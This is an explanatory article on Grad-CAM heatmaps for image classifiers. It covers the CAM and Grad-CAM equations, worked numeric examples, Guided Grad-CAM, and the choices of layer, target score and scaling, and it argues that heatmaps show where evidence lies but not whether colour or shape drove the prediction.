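# Grad-CAM: how its heatmaps are computed, and why they cannot tell colour from shape

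## What is a class heatmap, and what is it made from?

A class heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions counting in favour of one particular answer from an image classifier. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "the digit 3". Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is one of the most common methods for producing these heatmaps. It is mainly used on convolutional neural networks, which are classifiers that pass an image through many layers of small learned filters, and it doesn't require changing or retraining the network.

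Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits from training images in which nearly every 3 was red. It classifies a new red 3 correctly, and the heatmap covers the digit and leaves the black background dark. The network may have learned the shape of a 3, but it could equally have learned that red means 3, in which case it would also classify a red 7 as a 3. A user who wants to know whether the answer came from the colour, the shape or both may well conclude from the heatmap that it came from the shape.

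Grad-CAM's inventors introduced it in a 2016 paper, which they revised until 2019. It is still a default choice, at least in medical imaging. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) collected 61 studies that used an explanation method, and 36 of them used Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and its close relatives appear in 21 of the 32 studies reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*.

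### From pixels to feature maps

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue light (RGB). Pure red is (255, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255) and black is (0, 0, 0). A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, and these are the network's only input. In an image of a pure red 3 on a black background, the red values are 255 along the stroke and zero elsewhere, while the green and blue values are zero everywhere. The positions of the non-zero values give the digit's shape, and the fact that they are all red values gives its colour. The same pixels therefore carry both, and no separate number stands for either.

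A convolutional filter is a small block of numbers, often 3 by 3 pixels. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the image value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

The numbers in the filter determine which patches give a large sum. For example, a filter that covers a single pixel could compute red minus half of green minus half of blue. Pure red gives 255, while white and black both give 0, so this filter detects redness. Another filter could be 3 by 3, with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, and be applied to the sum of the three colour values. It gives 0 on any evenly coloured patch and 765 where black on the left meets pure red on the right. Replacing the red with pure blue gives the same result, so this filter detects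 vertical edges and ignores hue. On the red 3, both filters respond on or just beside the stroke.

The numbers in each filter are learned during training. The network processes labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce the network's errors. A learned filter may respond to a colour, an outline or some mixture that has no everyday name.

A feature map is the grid of sums that one filter produces across the image, usually with negative values set to zero. It is also called a channel, and channel number $k$ is usually written $A^k$. The numbers in the grid are called activations. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced Grad-CAM's predecessor CAM, describes a feature map as a map of where one visual pattern is present. This is an expectation based on earlier work, not something the paper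 proves. A feature map contains only the strength of the filter's response at each position. A large activation in the upper left means that the filter responded strongly there, but finding out what it responds to requires studying the filter.

Deeper layers apply the same procedure to the previous layer's feature maps, so their filters can respond to combinations of features, such as two adjacent edges, a curve, or a red curve. One layer can have many filters. Zhou and colleagues used 1,024 in the last convolutional layer of their networks.

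Between layers, the network usually shrinks its feature maps by pooling, which replaces each 2 by 2 block of cells with either the largest of the four values or their average. Each pooling step halves the height and width, so five steps reduce a 224 by 224 grid to 7 by 7. The cells keep their order, so the top left cell still comes from the top left part of the image. A deep feature map preserves position only roughly, because each cell in the 7 by 7 grid stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

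Zhou and colleagues got better results with a finer grid when they used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. With GoogLeNet, an image network whose last grid is 7 by 7, the class or the box was wrong for 49.3% of validation images, even with five guesses per image. When they removed some layers to keep a 14 by 14 grid, the error fell to 43.0%, although the altered network was slightly worse at naming the object. They attributed the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but they had also added a new convolutional layer and trained the network further, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grid size.

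The receptive field of a cell is the set of image pixels that can influence its value. After one 3 by 3 filter, the field is 3 by 3 pixels. A second 3 by 3 filter, applied to the output of the first, reaches one cell further on every side, so the field grows to 5 by 5. Pooling makes the field grow faster, because one step on the smaller grid spans several pixels of the image.

A network that classifies the 28 by 28 digit might have three pairs of 3 by 3 layers, with a pooling step after each of the first two pairs. If the network pads the borders so that only pooling shrinks the grid, its last feature maps are 7 by 7, and each cell stands for a 4 by 4 block of pixels. But each cell's receptive field is 32 by 32 pixels, which covers the entire image for a cell at the centre. A high activation in the middle of the digit may therefore reflect the whole curve of the 3 rather than the few pixels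 directly beneath the cell.

Some image classifiers, called vision transformers, have no feature maps of this kind. They cut the image into patches and exchange information among all the patches from one layer to the next, so it is unclear what should take the feature map's place. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close variant to these models. Most of these papers don't fully explain how they adapted it.

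### Class score, gradient and averaging

After the last convolutional layer, the network condenses its feature maps into one raw number per class. This number is the class score, or logit, written $y^c$ for class $c$. Class scores have no fixed scale and can be negative. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Grad-CAM starts from the raw class score, before the softmax, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes in its step-by-step recipe. A softmax probability mixes the evidence for one class with the evidence against its rivals. For example, if the only classes are "3", "7" and "8", with scores of 5, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the scores for 7 and 8 both drop to 0 while the score for 3 stays at 5, the probability of a 3 rises to 98.7%.

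The gradient of the class score with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the other inputs to the same step stay fixed. If raising one pixel's red value from 200 to 201 raises the score for "3" by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to that value is about 0.02. A negative gradient means that a small increase in the number would lower the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to correct the network during training, computes all these gradients in a single pass from the output back towards the image.

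Grad-CAM carries the gradient back only as far as the feature maps, usually those of the last convolutional layer, while some older methods carry it back to the pixels. The gradient at the feature maps measures how much the score for "3" would change if a given filter had responded a little more strongly at a given position.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For example, a unit might output 1 − a − b when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. When a and b are both 1, the output is 0 and a small change to either input leaves it at 0, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting both inputs to 0 would raise the output to 1. *Saliency Maps* calls this saturation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on heatmap methods, also warns that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which may not match what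 an input contributed to the result.

Global average pooling replaces a feature map with the average of its cells. A 2 by 2 map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 becomes 2, and so does a map with the 8 in the opposite corner or a 2 in every cell. The average therefore shows how much of a pattern the image contains, but not where it was.

Zhou and colleagues used networks that average each feature map just before the output layer, and compared one of them with a version that keeps only the largest cell of each map. The two recognised objects about equally well, with error rates of 13.2% for averaging and 13.9% for the maximum when allowed five guesses. Averaging gave somewhat better boxes around the objects, with an error rate of 43.0% compared with 45.3%. They attribute this to the fact that each additional part of an object that activates a filter raises the average, while a weaker response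 elsewhere doesn't change the maximum. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients for each feature map to get a single weight for that map.

A heatmap combines the feature maps, which supply the positions, with the gradients, which determine how heavily each map counts for the class. The result is a small grid with one number per cell. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and applies a colour scale, often from blue for low values to red for high ones. This scale is a display convention unrelated to the colours in the photograph, so a green 3 can have a bright red patch over it.

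### Cues, and two questions for a heatmap

A cue is a property of an image that a model can use to predict the class. A long neck is a cue for "giraffe".

A spurious cue is correlated with the label in the training data but not in general. If most photographs of cows show them on green pasture, the pasture becomes a cue for "cow" that fails when the cow is on a beach. In dental imaging, Al-Hammad and colleagues mention imaging artefacts and markers left by the recording process, which can lead a model to a correct output for a clinically meaningless reason.

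Cues overlap when the same pixels carry them, like a banana's yellow colour and curved shape. Covering the banana with a hand hides both. The cow and the pasture do not overlap in this sense, because a hand can cover one and leave the other visible. In the red 3, the colour is a spurious cue that also overlaps with the shape. Researchers create this combination on purpose in Coloured MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits.

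A user may look at a heatmap to find out which part of the image raised the class score. They may also want to know whether that part's colour, outline, texture or some combination of these raised it.

Heatmaps can highlight the same region even when the network is responding to different features there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three different people the heatmap concentrates on the eyes, but the network put one person in the 3–7 age group, another in the 25–32 group and the last at over 60. To find out why, the researchers used a further technique that collects example images for individual channels. They traced the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to more visible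 white of the eye and more distinct eyebrows, and the oldest to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. The exact wording of these descriptions is open to dispute, because a person has to look at the examples and name what they have in common, but the eye region can support three different answers however the features are described.

The other example from Achtibat and colleagues is closer to the red 3. A network classifies a bird as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, and the heatmap marks the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. They point out that the colour of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both may have been decisive, and that the heatmap does not show which. They also report that the heatmaps for birds almost always fall on the head or upper body, whatever the bird.

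Other researchers also say that heatmaps show where the important parts of an image are, but not what the classifier detects there. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduces a method for extracting the concepts behind a prediction, gives this as one reason heatmaps have had limited practical value. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that a heatmap can help identify the parts of an image that a classifier doesn't use, but gives no information about how the classifier uses the rest. Eshghi and colleagues are more positive. They also consider a heatmap an incomplete explanation, but find it a compact and readable account of location.

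A heatmap shows location, which may be all the user needs for the cow on grass, because the cow and the grass occupy different pixels. With the red 3, the user already knows where the digit is and is asking about its colour and shape, which are two properties of the same stroke.

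## How does Grad-CAM compute its heatmap?

Grad-CAM builds on class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on networks with a particular final stage. In those networks, the class score is a sum over positions in the image, and rearranging that sum gives the heatmap. Grad-CAM uses gradients to extend CAM to networks whose class scores have no such formula.

### The sum behind CAM

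CAM requires a network that turns its last feature maps into class scores in two steps. The network first averages each feature map over all positions (global average pooling). Then, for each class, it multiplies each average by a learned weight specific to that class and adds up the products.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of cells in one feature map, and let $w_k^c$ be the learned weight between channel $k$ and class $c$. The class score is then

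$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of addition doesn't affect a total, so the sum over positions can move to the outside:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The part in brackets now has one value for each position. These values form a grid, which is the CAM map, and their average is the class score.

For example, take two channels with 2 by 2 feature maps:

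$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps have an average of 1.5. If the weights for the class are 2 and −1, the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The CAM map is

$$2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its four cells add up to 6, so their average is again 1.5. The left column raises the score and the right column lowers it, by amounts we can read off exactly.

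Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each class score. The bias is not tied to any position, so it would not appear in the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and report that this has little or no effect on classification. They also write the pooling step as a plain sum, so the constant $1/Z$ is missing from their formulas.

Each class has its own weights, so one image can produce a different map for every class. In a photograph that Zhou and colleagues labelled "dome", the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

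CAM does not work directly on networks that have several fully connected layers after the last convolution. A fully connected layer gives every cell of every feature map its own weight for each of its outputs, and further layers then mix these outputs, so the network has no single weight $w_k^c$ for each channel. A user who wants a CAM map has to replace those layers with average pooling and retrain the network, which can make it less accurate. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that VGG-16, a network of this type, misclassifies 30.4% of validation images in its original form and 33.4% after this change.

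### The two equations and a worked example

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and calculates a substitute for the missing weight. Its first equation averages the gradients of the class score over all the cells of one channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The term $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to a single cell of channel $k$. The sum runs over all rows and columns, and dividing by $Z$ turns the total into an average. This average, $\alpha_k^c$, is the channel weight.

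The second equation uses these weights to combine the feature maps:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The grid $L^c$ is the heatmap before scaling and enlargement. It is the same size as the feature maps, which are 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

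Suppose that the two feature maps from the CAM example now come from a network with fully connected layers, and that backpropagation gives these gradients for the class of interest:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel weights are the averages of these two grids:

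$$\alpha_1^c = \frac{1+0+1+0}{4} = 0.5, \qquad \alpha_2^c = \frac{0-1+0-1}{4} = -0.5$$

The weighted sum of the feature maps is

$$0.5A^1 - 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU sets the two negative cells to zero, and dividing by the largest remaining value scales the map to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

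In the finished overlay, the upper left quarter of the image is brightest, the lower left quarter is half as bright, and the right half is dark.

The quantity $y^c$ can be any differentiable output of the network, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image-captioning model, using the gradient of the caption's log probability. In one photograph, the heatmap highlighted a pizza and a man but not a nearby woman, whom the caption didn't mention.

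### Why the gradients are averaged

In the example, the gradient for channel 1 is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right column. Averaging these four numbers gives a single weight of 0.5 for the whole channel, so the location of the channel's contribution depends only on its feature map.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, suggest that this averaging step probably comes from CAM's average pooling. They also point out that it can make the heatmap mark the wrong places, because a positive weight keeps the pattern of a channel's feature map and a negative weight inverts it, even where the individual gradients would have changed the pattern.

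Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average. To compare the two methods, they used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, keeping the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and boxing the largest connected region. With one guess per image, averaging got the class or the box wrong for 59.65% of images, and the maximum did so for 59.96%. They suggest that the maximum is more sensitive to noise, but a gap of 0.3 percentage points is weak support for either choice.

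Ignoring the signs of the gradients gave a lower error, 58.19%, but this version treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues note that its maps look somewhat worse, and that most of the test images contain only one class. Marking objects of other classes therefore adds little to the error on this test.

### What a channel weight measures

A channel weight describes how the score responds to small changes. If every cell of channel $k$ rises by the same small amount $\delta$, the score changes by approximately

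$$\Delta y^c \approx Z \, \alpha_k^c \, \delta$$

In the worked example, raising all four cells of channel 1 by 0.1 would raise the score by about 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow the feature maps. Grad-CAM treats those layers as a weighted sum, although they usually contain nonlinear steps.

Saturation can make a gradient understate what an input contributes, but a gradient can also overstate it. Suppose a channel has no effect on the class score until its average exceeds 1, and each unit above that adds two points. At an average of 1.5, removing the channel would lower the score by one point. But the gradient of the score with respect to the average is 2, so a linear estimate of the drop is 2 × 1.5 = 3 points. A large value in a Grad-CAM map therefore doesn't measure how much the score would fall if the pattern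 disappeared from the image.

### What the ReLU removes

A cell of the weighted sum is negative when the channels with negative weights outweigh the others there. Selvaraju and colleagues remove these cells because they want to show only what supports the class, and because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. They describe the remaining cells as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score. This wording is loose because the gradients refer to filter activations, not pixel brightness. For example, a filter that detects dark strokes on white paper would respond less if the strokes became brighter.

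Without the ReLU, the error in the box test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. One possible reason is the effect of negative values on scaling. If software stretches the unrectified map in the example from its lowest value to its highest, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper right cell now has a value of 0.25 and passes the 15% threshold, although it counts against the class.

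Grad-CAM adds up the channels before applying the ReLU, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. If channel 2 also had an activation of 4 in the upper left cell, its contribution there would be −2, which would cancel the +2 from channel 1 and leave the cell dark. A dark cell can therefore mean that no filter responded, that the contributions cancelled, or that the evidence there was negative. The sum also hides how much each channel contributed to a bright cell.

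### CAM as a special case

Grad-CAM can also run on a network with CAM's final stage, and there the two methods agree. In the formula for CAM's class score, each cell of channel $k$ appears once, multiplied by $w_k^c / Z$. The gradient is therefore the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The average of $Z$ equal numbers is that number, so

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

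All channel weights are smaller than CAM's weights by the same factor. In the CAM example, where the weights are 2 and −1 and the grid has four cells, Grad-CAM's weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each cell in the Grad-CAM map is a quarter of the corresponding cell in the CAM map. Dividing each map by its maximum removes this factor, and the two maps become identical if both go through the ReLU, which the original CAM doesn't include.

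The constant $1/Z$ can confuse readers who compare versions of the Grad-CAM paper. In the main text of an earlier version, Selvaraju and colleagues state that the two sets of weights are equal, but their proof in the appendix includes this factor. The weights are equal under Zhou and colleagues' convention, in which pooling is a plain sum.

Draelos and Carin list three common families of image classifiers that already have CAM's final stage: ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. On GoogLeNet, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same box error for CAM and Grad-CAM, 60.09% with one guess, as the derivation implies.

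In these networks the step from the last feature maps to the class score is linear, so the caution about small changes doesn't apply to it. Before the ReLU, each cell of the map is proportional to what the activations at that position add to the score. On VGG-16, which has to be altered for CAM, Grad-CAM's box error is lower than CAM's with one guess (56.51% compared with 57.20%) but higher with five (46.41% compared with 45.14%).

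### The procedure and its cost

The whole method fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
scores, A = run the network on the image    # A: feature maps, usually of the last convolutional layer
G = gradient of scores[c] with respect to A
for each channel k:
    alpha[k] = average of G[k] over all positions
L = sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k]
L = L with negative values set to 0
if the maximum of L is above 0:
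    L = L / maximum of L
heatmap = L enlarged to the size of the image
```

fchollet's *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (2020), a code example for the Keras software library, follows the same steps. The code first removes the softmax from the network's last layer, so that the gradient refers to the raw class score. It then colours the map, enlarges it and adds it to the photograph at 40% strength. One of the test photographs contains a dog and a cat, and the network's two highest scores are 4.61 for "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". Changing the class number in the code gives a separate map for each animal.

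Scaling discards the strength of the evidence. Maps with maximums of 2 and 0.02 both end up with a brightest cell of 1, and if their patterns match, the pictures are identical. Comparing the brightness of the dog's and cat's maps therefore doesn't show which animal the network detected more strongly.

The condition before the division handles maps that contain only zeros. A user reports such a map in *GradCam*, a discussion on the forum of the PyTorch software library, and a reply suggests that most of the gradients may be negative, possibly because the output is saturated. A map of zeros is not evidence that the network ignored the image.

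Enlargement fills in values that the network never computed. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which estimates each new pixel from the nearest cells, giving closer cells more weight. In the worked example, the two left cells have values of 1 and 0.5, so the enlarged map has a value of 0.75 halfway between them. This step gives a typical heatmap its smooth edges.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and one partial backward pass, which stops at the feature maps. A heatmap for a second class can reuse the forward pass and needs only another partial backward pass. Occlusion, an alternative method, covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the score changes. This takes a forward pass for every patch, or 196 passes for a 14 by 14 grid of positions. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that Grad-CAM is typically about ten times more efficient than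 such methods.

### Regions that count against a class

A small change to the first equation produces a map of the negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \left( -\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

The remaining steps stay the same. In the worked example the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and the map develops as follows:

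$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map contains exactly the cells that the ReLU removed from the ordinary one. No cell can be bright in both before enlargement.

Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. They expect that removing the objects in the marked regions would make the network more confident in the class. The calculation removes nothing from the image and relies on the same local approximation as the ordinary map, so a user would have to cover the regions and run the network again to confirm the prediction.

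The negated map can also miss evidence for a competing class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may raise the raw score for "dog" without lowering the raw score for "cat". The softmax probability of "cat" then falls, but the negated map for "cat" need not mark the dog, because it is computed from the raw score.

Some negative channel weights have no visible effect on either map. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a version of VGG-16 that recognises types of scene, and used an existing method to name the pattern each channel responds to. For a photograph of a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights had names such as "book" and "shelf", while those with the most negative weights had names such as "sky", "road" and "car". If the photograph has no sky, the "sky" channel's activations are close to zero, and multiplying them by a large negative weight still gives almost zero.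 The absence of sky therefore doesn't appear at any position in either map.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 heatmap can show where a cat is, but it is too coarse to show the cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the heatmap by an image of pixel-level gradients. This image comes from guided backpropagation, a method that *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced.

Guided backpropagation carries the gradient all the way back to the pixels but changes how each ReLU handles it. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets a gradient through only if its input was positive during the forward pass. The guided version also blocks every negative gradient. Suppose four units had forward inputs of 3, −1, 2 and −4, and the gradients arriving from the layer above are −2, 5, 1 and −3. Ordinary backpropagation passes on −2, 0, 1 and 0, while the guided version passes on 0, 0, 1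 and 0.

The method aims to keep the pixels that activate the network's units and leave out those that suppress them. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a review, compares the two versions on a ResNet and finds that the guided image has fewer high-scoring pixels and is slightly sharper. The guided image's values are no longer true gradients, because the method discards some of the terms that determine how the score would change.

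Guided backpropagation hardly distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained nearly identical images for the two animals. To build Guided Grad-CAM, they enlarge the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiply it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation image. A pixel with a guided backpropagation value of 0.8 stays at 0.8 where the heatmap is 1, drops to 0.4 where it is 0.5, and becomes 0 where it is 0. In the resulting map for "tiger cat", the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain and the dog disappears.

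The *Guided GradCAM* documentation page for Captum, a library of explanation methods, describes the same method and specifies a heatmap without negative values. Otherwise, the product of a negative heatmap value and a negative guided backpropagation value at a pixel would look like positive evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained objects from two classes, showed 43 online workers an explanation for one of the two classes, and asked which class it depicted. Guessing would give about 50% correct answers, and the workers scored 44.44% with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM.

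The sharp detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture comes entirely from the guided backpropagation image. Draelos and Carin cite research by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. A crisp outline of a red 3 may therefore come from the input, so it is weak evidence that the network used the digit's shape.

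## Which choices and variants change the heatmap?

Two people can run Grad-CAM on the same network and photograph and get different heatmaps. Users choose which layer supplies the feature maps and which output supplies the gradient, and programs scale the result differently. Vision transformers have no feature maps, so users must also decide what to use instead. Later methods such as Score-CAM and LayerCAM replace the averaged gradient with a different weight.

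### Layer

Early layers have finer grids. In the network for 28 by 28 digits, the first pair of layers produces feature maps with one cell per pixel, so a heatmap could follow the stroke of the 3. The last pair produces maps with only 7 by 7 cells. A coarse grid can miss thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps failed to mark the bicycles in one photograph, possibly because of the 14 by 14 grid.

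But early layers separate classes poorly. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an early image network, and the maps located the cat steadily less well at earlier layers. They also examined a 200-layer ResNet, whose layers are divided into groups by downsampling steps that shrink the grid. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, maps from the last group located both animals, while maps from earlier groups, before a downsampling step, failed to locate the requested animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed the same trend. This evidence comes from inspecting a few pictures, without a measured error rate.

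Averaging the gradients helps explain the problem. Suppose the left cell contains a cat and the right cell a dog, and an early channel that detects vertical edges has an activation of 3 in both. The gradients for "cat" are 0.2 on the left and −0.1 on the right. Their average is 0.05, so both cells receive 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the dog looks as important as the cat. A deeper channel that responds to cat ears has little activation on the dog, so using a single weight for both cells distorts the heatmap less.

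Software often chooses the layer for the user. According to its documentation, MATLAB's *gradCAM* function uses the last layer that still has spatial dimensions, which may not be suitable in a network with several candidate layers.

### Class score or softmax probability

Grad-CAM's inventors used the raw class score. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some implementations use the softmax probability instead, which is easier when someone else supplied the model and the raw scores are hard to access. MATLAB's Grad-CAM function uses the network's final layer by default, and the first example in its documentation selects the softmax layer.

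The difference follows from the softmax formula. Its logarithm is

$$\log p_c = y^c - \log \sum_j e^{y^j}$$

Let $A$ stand for a single activation. Differentiating the last term gives the gradient of every class score, weighted by that class's probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A}$$

The left side equals the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so multiplying by $p_c$ gives

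$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A} \right)$$

The bracket is the target's gradient minus the average gradient over all classes. In the earlier example, "3", "7" and "8" have probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If an activation raises all three scores at a rate of 1, the gradient is 1 for the raw score of "3" but 0 for its probability. If the activation raises only the score for "3" at that rate, the gradient of the probability is 0.936 × (1 − 0.936), or about 0.06.

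Averaging gradients and adding up channels preserve this relation, so it also holds for whole maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the softmax map, before the ReLU, is

$$M^c_{\text{softmax}} = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \left( M^c - M^j \right)$$

where $M^c$ is the map from the raw score for class $c$, also before the ReLU. Suppose a network knows only "cat" and "dog", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Over two cells, the raw map for "cat" is (4, 1) and the one for "dog" is (1, 4). The softmax map for "cat" is then 0.6 × 0.4 × (3, −3) = (0.72, −0.72). After the ReLU and scaling it becomes (1, 0), while the raw map for "cat" becomes (1, 0.25) and still marks the dog faintly.

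The softmax gradient approaches zero when the model is nearly certain, because the probabilities of all the rival classes do too. For the activation that raises only the target's score, the gradient falls from 0.06 to 0.0001 as the target's probability rises from 93.6% to 99.99%. Scaling would undo this shrinkage if the computer used exact numbers, but software usually stores about seven digits, so it rounds a probability of 0.99999999 to exactly 1. The gradient for the target's own score then becomes zero, and the map depends only on what remains of the gradients for the rivals' scores.

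The factor $p_c$ also shrinks the gradient for very unlikely classes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for a person to notice, and VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The raw-score map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. This helps a user locate the dog, but the map explains the score of a class that the network has practically ruled out.

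*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) argues against using raw scores. The researchers altered a network to add the same quantity to every class score, with the quantity depending on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same because a common term cancels in the softmax. The raw-score heatmaps became strongly distorted, while the softmax heatmaps didn't change. Because the alteration was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how large such a common term is in an ordinary network.

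Other researchers disagree about which target is better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to perform better with probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also generally favours probabilities, but makes an exception for Grad-CAM because of vanishing gradients. It suggests a third option, $\log p_c$, which removes the leading factor $p_c$ from the gradient. This helps with unlikely classes, but the bracket still shrinks when the model is nearly certain.

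The test can also favour one target. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that scoring maps by the target's probability gives an obvious advantage to a method that starts from this probability.

### Scaling

Dividing each map by its own maximum removes information about the strength of the evidence, which can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues used the unscaled maximum in a pointing test on a network's five most probable classes. For each class, they took the map's brightest cell as the object's location, or rejected the class if that cell's value was below a threshold. This threshold would not work on scaled maps. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier heatmap method.

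A user can compare the evidence for one class across several images by dividing all the maps by the same maximum. In the earlier example with maximums of 2 and 0.02, this makes the second map almost entirely dark.

Some programs use min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value before dividing by the range and can exaggerate small differences. For a map with the values 10, 9, 9 and 8, dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, while min-max scaling gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The last cell turns dark even though its value is 80% of the maximum.

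MATLAB's function returns unscaled values. It also offers nearest-neighbour enlargement, which shows each cell as a block and so makes the heatmap's real resolution visible. Eshghi and colleagues recommend that papers state the layer, the target, the scaling and any threshold, because differences in these settings make published heatmaps hard to compare.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer might divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It represents each patch as a token, which is a list of, say, 768 numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, a user arranges the 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, matching the positions of their patches. The first number of every token forms the first feature map, the second number forms the second, and so on. The user then rearranges the gradients the same way and applies Grad-CAM's two equations as before.

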